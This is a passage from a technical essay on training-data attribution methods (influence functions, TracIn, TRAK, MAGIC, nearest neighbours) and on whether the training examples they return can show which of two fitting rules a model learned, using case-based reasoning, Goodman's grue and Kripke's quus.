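*A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024) applied the result model to datasets of the kind used in machine learning. Each row became a case, with its features as the facts and its label as the outcome. Many features were numbers, so the researchers gave each feature a direction. In data on reoffending, for instance, being younger and having more earlier offenses both count toward a prediction that someone will reoffend. If a 30-year-old with five earlier offenses has the label "high risk", then a 24-year-old with ten must have that label too.

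A case is consistent if no other case in the dataset forces the opposite outcome. The table gives the percentage of consistent cases. Where it shows two figures, the first uses directions set by simple correlation and the second uses directions set by logistic regression, which fits weights to all the features together.

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Cases | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churn | Records of a fictional phone company's customers | 7,010 | 59.2%, 95.6% |
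| Admission | Partly invented data on university admission | 500 | 80.2%, 91.2% |
| Mushrooms | Descriptions of hypothetical mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8%, 100% |
| COMPAS | Whether people reoffended within two years | 5,873 | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, simplified | The same, with only age and earlier offenses as features | 1,342 | 4.2% |
| CORELS | A written rule applied to the simplified COMPAS data | 907 | 100% |
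| Tort | A formal version of Dutch law on wrongful acts | 1,024 | 98.6% |
| Welfare | A written rule for a fictional benefit | 99,988 | 71.1%, 48.5% |
| Welfare, simplified | Two of the rule's six conditions | 32,876 | 67.3%, 66% |

COMPAS is a commercial tool that American courts have used to predict reoffending, but the labels here record whether people reoffended, not the tool's predictions. A few unusual people caused most of the inconsistency. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 earlier offenses who did not reoffend. If his case is treated as a precedent, the same outcome must hold for 4,036 people who looked no riskier than him on any feature, but 1,765 of them reoffended. Van Woerkom and colleagues comment that nobody should expect one person's behavior to set a precedent for anyone else's.

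They then replaced the labels in the simplified data with those given by a short rule, which predicts reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%, although the ages and offense counts came from the same records. Consistency therefore depends heavily on where the labels come from.

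Consistency can be low even when an exact rule produced every label, as in the welfare data. That rule awards pensioners a benefit for visiting a spouse in the hospital, but the hospital must be near if the spouse is an inpatient and far away if the spouse is an outpatient. Distance therefore has no single direction, so the result model fits badly. When the researchers removed distance and two other features that had no single direction, and rewrote the rule to match, consistency was 100%.

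Full consistency does not identify the rule either. The CORELS data contain nobody over 75 with more than three earlier offenses. A rule that made an exception for such people would fit all 907 cases as well as the rule that produced the labels. A 76-year-old with four earlier offenses is therefore a separating case, and no precedent in the data forces an answer for it.

These percentages describe the data, not a model trained on it. Logistic regression, for example, adds up weighted features, and the researchers used the signs of its weights to set the directions in the COMPAS data. If it predicts by applying a cutoff to the total, its predictions can never violate the a fortiori constraint, even though 92% of the labels it learned from conflict with some other case. Conversely, a network could memorize the fully consistent CORELS data and still answer new cases erratically.

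The same gap affects explanations that cite training examples as precedents. In 2022, Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma based such a method on the formal theory of precedent. It treats the model as a black box, so it can cite a training example that justifies an output even if that example had little effect on the model. To apply the consistency test to the model, an investigator could replace the dataset's labels with the model's answers, including answers to new cases. Van Woerkom and colleagues similarly suggest taking the direction of each feature from the model under examination, since an explanation should reflect how the model treats the features. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model applies a rule or weighs features, because both can satisfy the constraint.

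## How do attribution methods choose their examples?

Attribution methods differ in how they define an example's effect. Some estimate what would change if the example were removed from the training data. Others add up how much the model improved on the query each time it trained on the example. Nearest-neighbor explanations don't measure effects and are based only on similarity to the query. These choices, and the approximations that make each method practical to compute, determine which examples an investigator sees.

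In the formulas below, z is a training example, n is the number of training examples, q is the query, θ stands for the model's final parameters, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on z.

### Removing one example

The leave-one-out effect of z on q is

L(q, θ₋z) − L(q, θ),

where θ₋z stands for the parameters that result from training on everything except z. A positive value means that z helped. An investigator can also replace the loss with another number, such as the output itself.

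This definition works for any kind of model, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note, but scoring every example takes n + 1 training runs. Training is also partly random, so two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to z. Averaging over repeated runs helps, but halving the uncertainty takes four times as many runs.

Leave-one-out effects can also miss examples that matter together. If the training data contain two copies of an example, removing either copy may change nothing, even though removing both would change a lot. Likewise, removing any single level of the coin game would probably make little difference.

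A cheaper approach is to train many models on random subsets of the data, so that each run provides evidence about every example. Feldman and Zhang proposed leaving out about 30% of the examples each time, then comparing the average loss of the models that trained on z with that of the models that did not. A datamodel instead fits a function that predicts the output from the list of included examples. In its simplest form,

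output ≈ b + β₁w₁ + β₂w₂ + … + βₙwₙ,

where wᵢ is 1 if the training data included example i and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and βᵢ is the example's score. This form assumes that the effects of examples add up. It copes better with the two copies, since some subsets contain only one of them and reveal its effect.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that scores from many retrained models describe what a training procedure produces on average, not how one particular model came about. This matters when we want to know which rule a model learned. In the bracket experiment, for example, an average would mix the examples' effects on models that counted brackets with their effects on models that checked nesting.

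### The influence function

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts a formula from statistics that estimates the leave-one-out effect without retraining. The formula gives z very slightly more weight instead of removing it. Let R(θ) be the average training loss, and let θ(ε) be the parameters that minimize R(θ) + εL(z, θ), where ε is the extra weight.

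1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H·dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ) = 0. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. Therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ).
3. By the chain rule, the query's loss changes at the rate −∇L(q, θ)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). The superscript ᵀ indicates a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results.
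4. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so removing z corresponds to ε = −1/n. The estimated leave-one-out effect is

(1/n) ∇L(q, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

Suppose a model always outputs the same number θ, with a loss of ½(θ − y)² on a desired output y. If the desired outputs are 1, 2 and 6, the best θ is their mean, 3. The gradient for the last example is 3 − 6 = −3, and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this example will change θ by −1. The true change is −1.5, since the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5. The formula divides by n where the exact answer divides by n − 1, so with 1,000 examples they would differ by 0.1%.

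The Hessian measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction of parameter space around the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks an example's effect in directions where the rest of the data constrain the parameters tightly, and enlarges it where they constrain them loosely. Koh and Liang showed why this matters with a simple model that told handwritten 1s from 7s. The formula counted every training image of a 7 as helpful for recognizing a 7 until they included the inverse Hessian, which showed that many were harmful. Those images looked so unlike the query that they made the model less likely to call it a 7.

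The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training has reached it. The two-parameter model ax + b breaks the first assumption when its only training example turns 2 into 6. Raising a by 1 and lowering b by 2 leaves the training loss unchanged, and doing this twice turns "add four" (x + 4) into "multiply by three" (3x). The curvature in that direction is zero, so H has no inverse.

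The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. Even with damping, the example's influence score is zero, because the model fits its only example perfectly and the example's gradient is therefore zero. Yet its leave-one-out effect on the answer for input 5 is 11. Hammoudeh and Lowd argue that this kind of error arises partly because the influence formula resembles further training from the final parameters, whereas leave-one-out retraining starts from the beginning.

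### Approximating the curvature

For a model with p parameters and n training examples, computing and inverting H, the Hessian of the training loss, takes on the order of np² + p³ operations. With a billion parameters, p³ is 10²⁷. Koh and Liang avoid computing the full inverse. For each query q, they solve for H⁻¹∇L(q, θ) iteratively, then take its dot product with each training example's gradient.

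K-FAC, a widely used approximation, works one layer at a time. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, explain that it starts from the Gauss–Newton matrix, a stand-in for the Hessian that never has negative curvature. For each layer, it approximates this matrix as

G ≈ A ⊗ S, so that G⁻¹ ≈ A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹.

A records how the layer's inputs vary together, and S does the same for the gradients at its outputs. The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole of the other. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so G has a trillion entries, but A and S have only a million each. Replacing G with A and S requires ignoring interactions between layers and treating a layer's inputs as independent of its output gradients. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along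 each one with another pass through the training set.

### Comparing gradients

TracIn (Pruthi et al., 2020) measures how much the query's loss fell when the model trained on example z. If each training step used only one example, we could credit that example with the whole change in the query's loss at that step, and the credits would add up to the total change over training.

In practice each step uses a batch of examples, so TracIn estimates each one's share. A small step that lowers the loss on z changes the loss on q in proportion to the dot product of their gradients. Adding these products over checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from different points in training, gives

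TracIn(z, q) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ)ᵀ ∇L(q, θₜ),

where θₜ stands for the parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ for the step size. The score is high if the same parameter changes would reduce both losses. This version scores every example at every checkpoint, whether or not it was in a recent batch. Otherwise, two identical examples could get very different scores merely because training used them at different times.

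For input 5 in the two-parameter model, TracIn matches the leave-one-out effect of 11, whereas the influence function gave zero. Both the TracIn score and the leave-one-out effect are the same whichever rule the model learned.

A gradient has one entry per parameter, so storing one for every training example of a large model is impractical. Several methods therefore make each gradient much shorter by multiplying it by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarity between gradients. In tests on an image model and a text model, *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* (2023) found that the frequency of errors in similarity fell exponentially with their size.

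*TRAK* (2023) combines these projections with a regression on the network's gradients, which approximates the network well. It usually averages over several trained models or checkpoints. TrackStar also compresses gradients, but corrects them with a matrix of how they vary together, a rough substitute for the Hessian. It then scales each gradient to the same length so that examples with unusually large gradients do not dominate.

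That scaling can change which examples rank highest. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used it to score sentences by their effect on factual answers. With K-FAC, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as a place name and a date. The researchers attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

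### Following the whole training run

Training is a sequence of steps, so one can also calculate how a change at one step carries through all the later ones. This is called unrolling. For plain gradient descent with T steps, removing z from step s changes the query's final loss by approximately

ηₛ ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [(I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − ηₛ₊₁Hₛ₊₁)] ∇L(z, θₛ),

where θ_T stands for the final parameters, Hₜ for the Hessian at step t, and I for the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Each factor in the brackets shows how much of the original change survives one more step.

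In the two-parameter model, each training step halves any change in the direction that affects the training example's output. A change in the flat direction, which runs between "multiply by three" and "add four", would last until the end of training. But the example's gradient never points in that direction, so training on it cannot move the model from one rule to the other.

Unrolling is related to the influence function. If the curvature is a constant h and z contributes to every step, the surviving effects add up to η + η(1 − ηh) + η(1 − ηh)² + …, which approaches 1/h. So the inverse Hessian summarizes the effects of a long training run near a single minimum. Unrolling works even if training has not reached a minimum, and it can distinguish an example used early from one used late.

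The formula assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train large networks with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each parameter and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* that this mismatch was a major source of error, and they derived a version of the formula for AdamW.

Unrolling every training step also requires a lot of memory. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature stay statistically similar within each one, so it needs only a handful of checkpoints.

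MAGIC computes exact derivatives through the actual training run. It fixes the starting weights and data order, so its scores describe one model instead of an average over seeds. It also requires smooth training, where a small change in an example's weight produces only a small change in the derivative. Many standard training procedures are not smooth. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the scores then leave out whatever the model learned in those steps.

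Even an exact derivative describes only small changes in an example's weight. In the two-parameter model, giving the example 99% of its original weight leads to almost the same final answer, so MAGIC's score would approach zero as training continued. Only removing the example completely has a large effect. Ilyas and Engstrom similarly found that MAGIC predicted the effect of removing 1% of the training data almost perfectly, but was less accurate for removing 20%.

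| Method | Main assumptions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | None about the model | n + 1 training runs, more to average out randomness |
| Datamodels | Effects of examples add up | Many training runs, which all queries can share |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Training has reached a minimum; layers do not interact | One or two passes to fit the curvature, plus a gradient for each example |
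| TracIn | Plain gradient descent; a few checkpoints represent the run | A gradient for each example at each checkpoint |
| TRAK | A regression on gradients approximates the network | A gradient for each example in each of several models or checkpoints |
| TrackStar | Variation among gradients can stand in for curvature | One pass to fit the correction, plus a gradient for each example |
| SOURCE | Gradients and curvature are steady within each segment | Curvature and gradients at several checkpoints (six in the original experiments) |
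| MAGIC | Smooth training with fixed randomness | Three to five times the cost of training, for each query |

The best attribution method depends partly on the number of queries. For one query about a small image classifier, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one processor, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. But the computation MAGIC needs grows in proportion to the number of queries, while the computation the other two need stays roughly constant. Sindlinger and colleagues left out MAGIC and SOURCE for this reason when they studied language models. Even with the methods they kept, they scored a sample of 5 million sentences instead of the full training data.

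*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation MAGIC needs by passing combinations of queries through a single calculation and estimating the individual scores from the results. MAGIC can also treat a model's overall performance as one query. *GUILD* (2026) does this in imitation learning, where a system learns by copying demonstrations. It estimates how giving each demonstration more or less weight would change the system's performance in the setting where it will operate.

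### Nearest neighbors

A nearest-neighbor explanation requires two choices. The first is where to compare examples, which could be the raw input or any layer of the network. Early layers of an image classifier tend to respond to edges and textures, and later ones to features that separate the classes, so the neighbors can change from layer to layer. The second is how to measure closeness. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, while cosine similarity compares only their directions.

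Deep k-nearest neighbors, which Papernot and McDaniel proposed in 2018, finds the k closest training examples at every layer and checks how many have the label the model predicted. If many of them have other labels, the training data give the prediction little support.

A nearest-neighbor classifier counts the labels of the training examples closest to the query, so those examples determine its answer. A neural network computes its answer from its parameters, and the closest example may have had no effect on the parameters that matter for that query. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) analyzes a linear model that shows this.

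A smaller version needs only two training examples. Each input is a pair of numbers, and the desired output is their sum, so (1, 0) should give 1 and (0, 3) should give 3. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. Training minimizes the squared errors plus the squares of the weights, which gives weights of 0.5 and 0.9.

For the query (0, 1), the model outputs 0.9. The nearest training example is (1, 0), at a distance of about 1.4, while (0, 3) is at a distance of 2. Removing (1, 0) changes only the first weight, which the model multiplies by zero for this query, so the output stays at exactly 0.9 and the nearest example has no leave-one-out effect. Removing the farther example, (0, 3), reduces the output to 0.

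Cosine similarity would have picked the right example here, since (0, 3) points in the same direction as the query. But it can also fail, for example when the training data contain two copies of (0, 3) and there is no penalty on the weights. The model then fits both copies exactly, and removing either one changes nothing.

Koh and Liang also found a gap between similarity and influence in models that distinguished dogs from fish. They compared a neural network with a simpler classifier based on pixel distance, using an image of a fish that both had classified correctly. In the simpler classifier, the influential training images were mostly close to that image, and fish helped the classification while dogs hurt it. In the network, influence depended much less on pixel distance, and some of the most helpful images were of dogs. These differences showed that the models had reached the same answer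 in different ways, but the researchers had to interpret the images themselves to conclude that the network had picked up on the distinctive look of clownfish.

### Predictions as sums over examples

For some models, a prediction is exactly a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. Representer points, a method that Yeh and colleagues introduced in 2018, use this fact. Suppose a linear model minimizes its average loss plus a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared parameters and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the gradient to zero and solving for θ gives

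f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢᵀx, with αᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/(λn),

where f(x) is the prediction for input x, xᵢ is the input of training example i, and ℓ′ᵢ is the rate at which the loss on that example rises with the model's output for it. Each term in the sum is one example's contribution.

Yeh and colleagues apply this to a neural network by treating everything before the last layer as fixed and using that layer's inputs in place of x. The calculation is very fast, but it requires the last layer to be at a minimum of the loss, which usually means training that layer further. It also ignores how examples shaped the earlier layers, and Hammoudeh and Lowd report that some attacks on training data are visible only in a network's first layer.

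Pedro Domingos made a broader claim in "Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine" (2020). A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts by adding up weighted similarities to the training examples. The argument is short. Each training step moves the parameters along the gradients of the training examples, so it changes the output for a new input x in proportion to the dot products between those gradients and the gradient for x. Adding up all the steps gives

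f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ),

where f₀ is the model before training, K averages the gradient dot products over the run, and aᵢ reflects how strongly the loss pushed on example i. The result is exact only for infinitely small steps. The weights aᵢ may also depend on x, whereas an ordinary kernel machine has fixed weights, so the name is somewhat generous.

In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the output for input x is (x, 1). For inputs 5 and 2, the kernel is 5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 11. The example's weight is 1, so it again contributes 11 under either rule. The whole difference between the rules therefore comes from f₀, which no list of training examples includes. In a large network, the starting parameters also affect how the kernel develops, so models that learned different rules may have different lists.

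If a prediction is a weighted sum over examples, the contributions, together with f₀ where there is one, account for the output completely. A model that can be described as comparing new cases with stored ones can still have a general rule. For an input (x₁, x₂), the model with weights 0.5 and 0.9 outputs 0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂, which is a general rule. Its output is also 0.5 times the dot product of the input with the stored example (1, 0), plus 0.3 times its dot product with (0, 3). The two descriptions agree on every possible input.

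Domingos's result also applies to a model that has learned the exact rule "multiply by three". Because the result covers both models that learn simple rules and models that memorize, it is not evidence that any particular model lacks a rule.

### Which part of the example mattered?

All these methods produce ranked lists of examples, but the lists don't show which property of the examples mattered, and the obvious guess may be wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues examined the top ten sentences for facts such as the capital of France. Only 19% of those sentences mentioned both entities in the fact, such as Paris and France, while 66% mentioned just one.

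Koh and Liang's formula can be extended to individual features by calculating how an example's influence would change if its input changed slightly. They tested this on a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to the hospital. They removed all but four children from the training data, and three of those four had returned. The model then made mistakes about many other children. For one of these mistakes, the four children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The extended formula showed that the feature marking a patient as a child contributed significantly to this influence. Inspecting the model's weights had not revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than this one.

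That result was easy to read because every feature had a name. Images have only pixels, and Bacha and George's training feature attribution tries to show which of them mattered. It first scores each training image by the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query's:

S(z, q) = cos(∇L(z, θ), ∇L(q, θ)).

It then differentiates S with respect to each pixel of the training image, which gives a map of the pixels where a small change would most affect the score. The map depends on the query. For a training image that showed both a person and a dog, the map highlighted the person when the query was a person and the dog when the query was a dog.

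To test the maps, Bacha and George kept only the highest-scoring pixels of an image, replaced the rest with an average color, and trained the model for one more step on the result. Keeping the top 20% of pixels lowered the loss on the query by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08. The advantage was statistically clear when they kept between 10% and 60% of the pixels. The model had not trained on these images before, so the test shows that the maps identify pixels that would affect further training, but it doesn't directly show what mattered in the original run.

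The paper's most relevant experiment used a model trained with a known shortcut. The training images of sheep had a red square added to the bottom right corner, but those of cows did not. The model then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard method for highlighting important parts of the test image highlighted the sheep, since the image had no square. Training feature attribution highlighted the red square in the most influential training image.

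The highlighted pixels come closer to a rule than a list of sheep pictures would, but someone still has to describe what they have in common. The model may have learned to look for a red square, anything red, or any patch in that corner, and the same pixels fit all three descriptions. Testing the model on a picture with a blue square in that corner, or a red one somewhere else, would help to tell them apart.

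## Can examples decide between two rules that both fit them?

If every training level of the coin game has the coin against the wall, then so will every level that an attribution method returns. This suggests a simple argument that attribution cannot show which rule the agent learned:

1. An attribution method explains an output by returning training examples.
2. Every training example fits both candidate rules.
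3. An example that fits both rules gives no reason to think that the model learned one rather than the other.
4. Therefore, the returned examples cannot show which rule the model learned.

Philosophers call this problem underdetermination, because the evidence fits more than one hypothesis. The second premise is true by definition while both rules remain candidates. "Go to the wall" stops being a candidate once the training data include a level that it gets wrong. The first premise is weaker, because attribution methods return scores as well as examples, and most methods compute those scores from the model.

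### Green emeralds and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known version of the problem in 1955. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains that he invented the word "grue" for things that are green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined by then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and so also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both fit these observations, but they make different predictions about the first emerald examined after t.

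Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a time, since whether a word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before t, and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t, and bleen otherwise, so for them the definition of "green" would mention a time. Goodman's own solution was to favor words that people have already used in many successful predictions.

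Machine-learning researchers usually describe the same gap in terms of inductive bias. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that logic alone doesn't require any relationship between seen and unseen data, so any prediction about unseen data depends on further assumptions. A network's assumptions come partly from how it represents its inputs, which can make one rule easier to learn than another, much as a language can make "green" simpler than "grue".

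### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke developed a related puzzle in a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose a woman has only added numbers below 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both rules, but if she meant quus, she should have answered 5 this time.

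According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the skeptic lets her know everything about her past behavior and her own mind, and still challenges her to name the fact that makes plus the rule she meant. The challenge is therefore not just that it is hard to find out what she meant. She could cite a general instruction she learned as a child, but the skeptic can reinterpret its words in the same way.

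A popular reply is that she meant plus because she was disposed to answer 125. Kripke objected that some numbers are too large for her to add, so the skeptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those. He also objected that a disposition determines what she will answer, not what she should answer, so it doesn't explain what would make an answer a mistake.

An investigator can enter 68 + 57 into a trained model. If the answer is 125, the model isn't computing the original version of quus. So in the behavioral sense, the model's rule is a matter of fact wherever someone can test it. Kripke's objections still matter because other versions of quus remain possible, and a wrong answer could be either a mistake in adding or a correct application of another rule.

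*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) reports a real case of this kind. Its addition models were nearly perfect on sums of the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned addition should keep working on longer numbers, or at least get worse gradually. The collapse is fair evidence that the models had not learned addition, but it comes from testing longer sums. No one could have predicted it from the skeptic's argument alone, since that argument applies equally to a model that gets every sum right.

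### Scores that depend on the model

The main objection to the underdetermination argument is that attribution scores may differ depending on which rule the model learned, even when the training examples are the same. TracIn and influence functions use the model's gradients, so they might rank the levels differently for an agent that relies on the wall than for one that relies on the coin. ModelDiff compares two training procedures by looking for differences of this kind.

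This objection cannot help methods that never use the model. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) presents one for image generators and acknowledges that it gives the same scores for every model trained on the same data. The paper defends this by reporting that attribution scores were consistent across several architectures and training methods. If scores were also consistent across models that had learned different rules, examining the model would not help much either. However, the image generators in the paper may all have generalized in much the same way.

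The two-parameter model from earlier sections gives one reason to doubt the objection, because its training example had the same effect whether the model had learned to multiply or to add. Which rule it learned depended entirely on its starting values. In the next example, both models start from zero and differ only in how they represent the wall.

### Two models of the coin game

Let a be +1 if the coin is to the agent's right and −1 if it is to the left, and let b be the same for the wall. The model's output is

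f = ua + v(sb),

where a positive output means "go right". Training adjusts the weights u and v. The number s is fixed and sets how prominent the wall is in the model's input. There are two training cases. In one, the coin and the wall are both on the right and the desired output is 1. In the other, both are on the left and the desired output is −1.

1. The first case requires u + sv = 1. The second requires −u − sv = −1, which is the same equation, so infinitely many pairs of weights fit the data.
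2. Gradient descent from zero changes v by s times as much as u at every step, because the wall's input is s times as large. So v = su. This is also the solution with the smallest weights, known as the minimum-norm fit.
3. Substituting gives u(1 + s²) = 1, so u = 1/(1 + s²) and v = s/(1 + s²).
4. The trained model is therefore f = (a + s²b)/(1 + s²).

If s = 3, this is 0.1a + 0.9b, so the model's output depends mostly on the wall. If s = 1/3, it is 0.9a + 0.1b, so the output depends mostly on the coin. Both models output exactly 1 and −1 on the training cases.

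When the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right, the first model outputs −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8 and goes toward the wall. The second outputs −0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8 and goes toward the coin.

Removing either training case changes nothing in either model, because the other case supplies the same equation. We can also split each output into contributions from the two cases, as in the sums over examples in the previous section. The two cases always contribute equally, so their contributions give no reason to rank one case above the other in either model.

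| Score of each training case | Wall-following model (s = 3) | Coin-following model (s = 1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect, on any query | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution when coin and wall are both on the right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contribution when the coin is on the left and the wall on the right | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The last row supports the objection, since the contributions have opposite signs in the two models. But the contributions differ only on the separating query, where they add up to the model's answer. Running that query is enough to see that one model went to the wall and the other to the coin.

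Richer data can strengthen the objection. Suppose the coin and the wall can also vary in size. Level A has a coin of size 3 and a wall of size 1, and level B has these sizes swapped. The query is an ordinary level where both objects have size 1. Both objects are on the right in all three levels. The gradient similarity between the query and a level is the product of the coin sizes plus s² times the product of the wall sizes. For the wall-following model, this is 3 + 9 = 12 for A and 1 + 27 = 28 for B. For the coin-following model, it is about 3.1 for A and 1.3 for B. The ranking of A and B therefore reverses between the two models, even though both rules lead to going right in all three levels.

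So the underdetermination argument is too strong as a general claim. Examples that fit both rules can still get different scores if they show one feature more prominently than the other. An investigator who already suspects the coin and the wall could use these differences as a clue. They are weaker evidence than a separating query would give, though, because large walls might coincide with some other feature that the model uses.

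### When one training case decides

Adding a third training case to the original two, with the coin on the right, the wall on the left and a desired output of 1, requires u − sv = 1. Together with u + sv = 1, this gives u = 1 and v = 0, so both models become f = a. They go to the coin wherever the wall is, so they output −1 when the coin is on the left and the wall is on the right.

Removing the new case returns each model to its earlier answer. The wall-following model's answer moves from −1 to 0.8, a change of 1.8, while the coin-following model's moves from −1 to −0.8, a change of 0.2. Removing either of the original cases changes nothing, because the other one gives the same equation.

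In this situation, the leave-one-out effect identifies the only training case that separates the two rules, and its size shows whether the case reversed the model's behavior or only strengthened it. The influence function would miss the case because the model fits it exactly, so its gradient is zero.

The scores of 1.8 and 0.2 also come from two models that now give the same answer to every input. The scores differ because the models would have learned different rules without the new case. Different scores are therefore not enough to show that two models follow different rules, just as the equal scores on the ordinary query did not show that they followed the same rule.

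The calculation assumes that the model fits every training case. A real agent may keep using a rule that some of its training levels contradict. Langosco and colleagues trained maze agents with the cheese at a random spot within a region in the upper right corner. The agents still used location as a stand-in for the cheese unless the region was quite large. A separating case in the training data therefore doesn't prove that the model learned the rule it supports.

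### Copies hide the deciding case

Suppose the training data contain two copies of the new case. Removing one changes nothing, because the other still requires u − sv = 1. All four training cases now have a leave-one-out effect of zero, so the ranking no longer shows which of them decided between the rules. *Integrated Influence* (2025) explains that, in general, removing an example takes away only the information unique to it.

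Wambaugh's inversion test fails in the same way when a court gives two independent grounds for a decision. Both the inversion test and the leave-one-out effect test whether something is necessary, but here either ground, or either copy, is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Hammoudeh and Lowd draw this distinction for training data, where most influence methods identify necessary examples, whereas a coreset is a small subset sufficient to stand in for the whole dataset.

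The failure does less harm in law, because the judge has usually stated both grounds and a lawyer can read them. A reader can't tell from a list of zeros that there is a deciding case to look for.

The copies don't have to be identical. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made their agent much more likely to pursue it. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that would be 2,000 levels with different layouts that all train the agent to pursue the coin. Removing any one of them would probably make no noticeable difference.

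Training on random subsets helps a little. Suppose each subset leaves out 30% of the examples, as in Feldman and Zhang's method, and always keeps some ordinary levels. One of the two copies then matters only when the other is missing. For the wall-following model, each copy's average effect is about 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54. With ten copies, a given copy matters only when the other nine are missing, so its average effect falls to about 1.8 × 0.3⁹, or 0.00004. Detecting an effect that small would take an enormous number of training runs.

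### Removing groups

The natural remedy is to remove all the copies together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) defines a leave-group-out effect, which is the leave-one-out effect with a whole group removed instead of one example. In the coin game, removing both copies changes the wall-following model's answer by the full 1.8 again.

But the investigator has to choose which group to remove. Trying every group is impractical, because a million training examples contain about 500 billion pairs, and the right group may have thousands of members. Removing all levels where the coin is away from the wall would be a good choice, but only someone who already suspected that the wall mattered would think of it. So group removal is better suited to testing a suspected rule than to discovering one. Grouping examples automatically by their features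 or gradients might find a useful group without a prior suspicion, but someone would still have to work out what its members had in common.

Retraining without each possible group of examples is impractical, so the standard shortcut is to add up the influence scores of a group's members. This sum can badly underestimate the combined effect of identical examples. Suppose a model outputs a single number θ, and its total loss is 9 × ½(θ − 1)² + ½θ². The first term comes from nine identical examples that pull θ toward 1, and the second is a penalty that pulls it toward 0. The loss is lowest at θ = 0.9, and removing all nine examples would lower θ to 0. At θ = 0.9, each example's gradient is −0.1 and the total curvature is 10, so the influence formula predicts that removing one example will lower θ by 0.1/10 = 0.01. Adding up the nine scores gives 0.09, a tenth of the true effect of 0.9.

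The scores can still rank groups well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups for each of five datasets, with each group containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. They formed some groups from examples with similar features or gradients and others from examples with high influence on a test case, then retrained simple classifiers with one group removed at a time. Predicted effects were usually too small, but the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99. Koh and colleagues also constructed counterexamples, so the good ranking depends on properties of real datasets that nobody had fully explained. Their classifiers had a single best solution, unlike most neural networks.

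Heo and colleagues correct the sum by adding a term for each pair of examples in the group. Their estimate is

(1/n) Σᵢ ∇L(q, θ)ᵀuᵢ + (1/2n²) Σᵢⱼ uᵢᵀH_q uⱼ, with uᵢ = H⁻¹∇L(zᵢ, θ),

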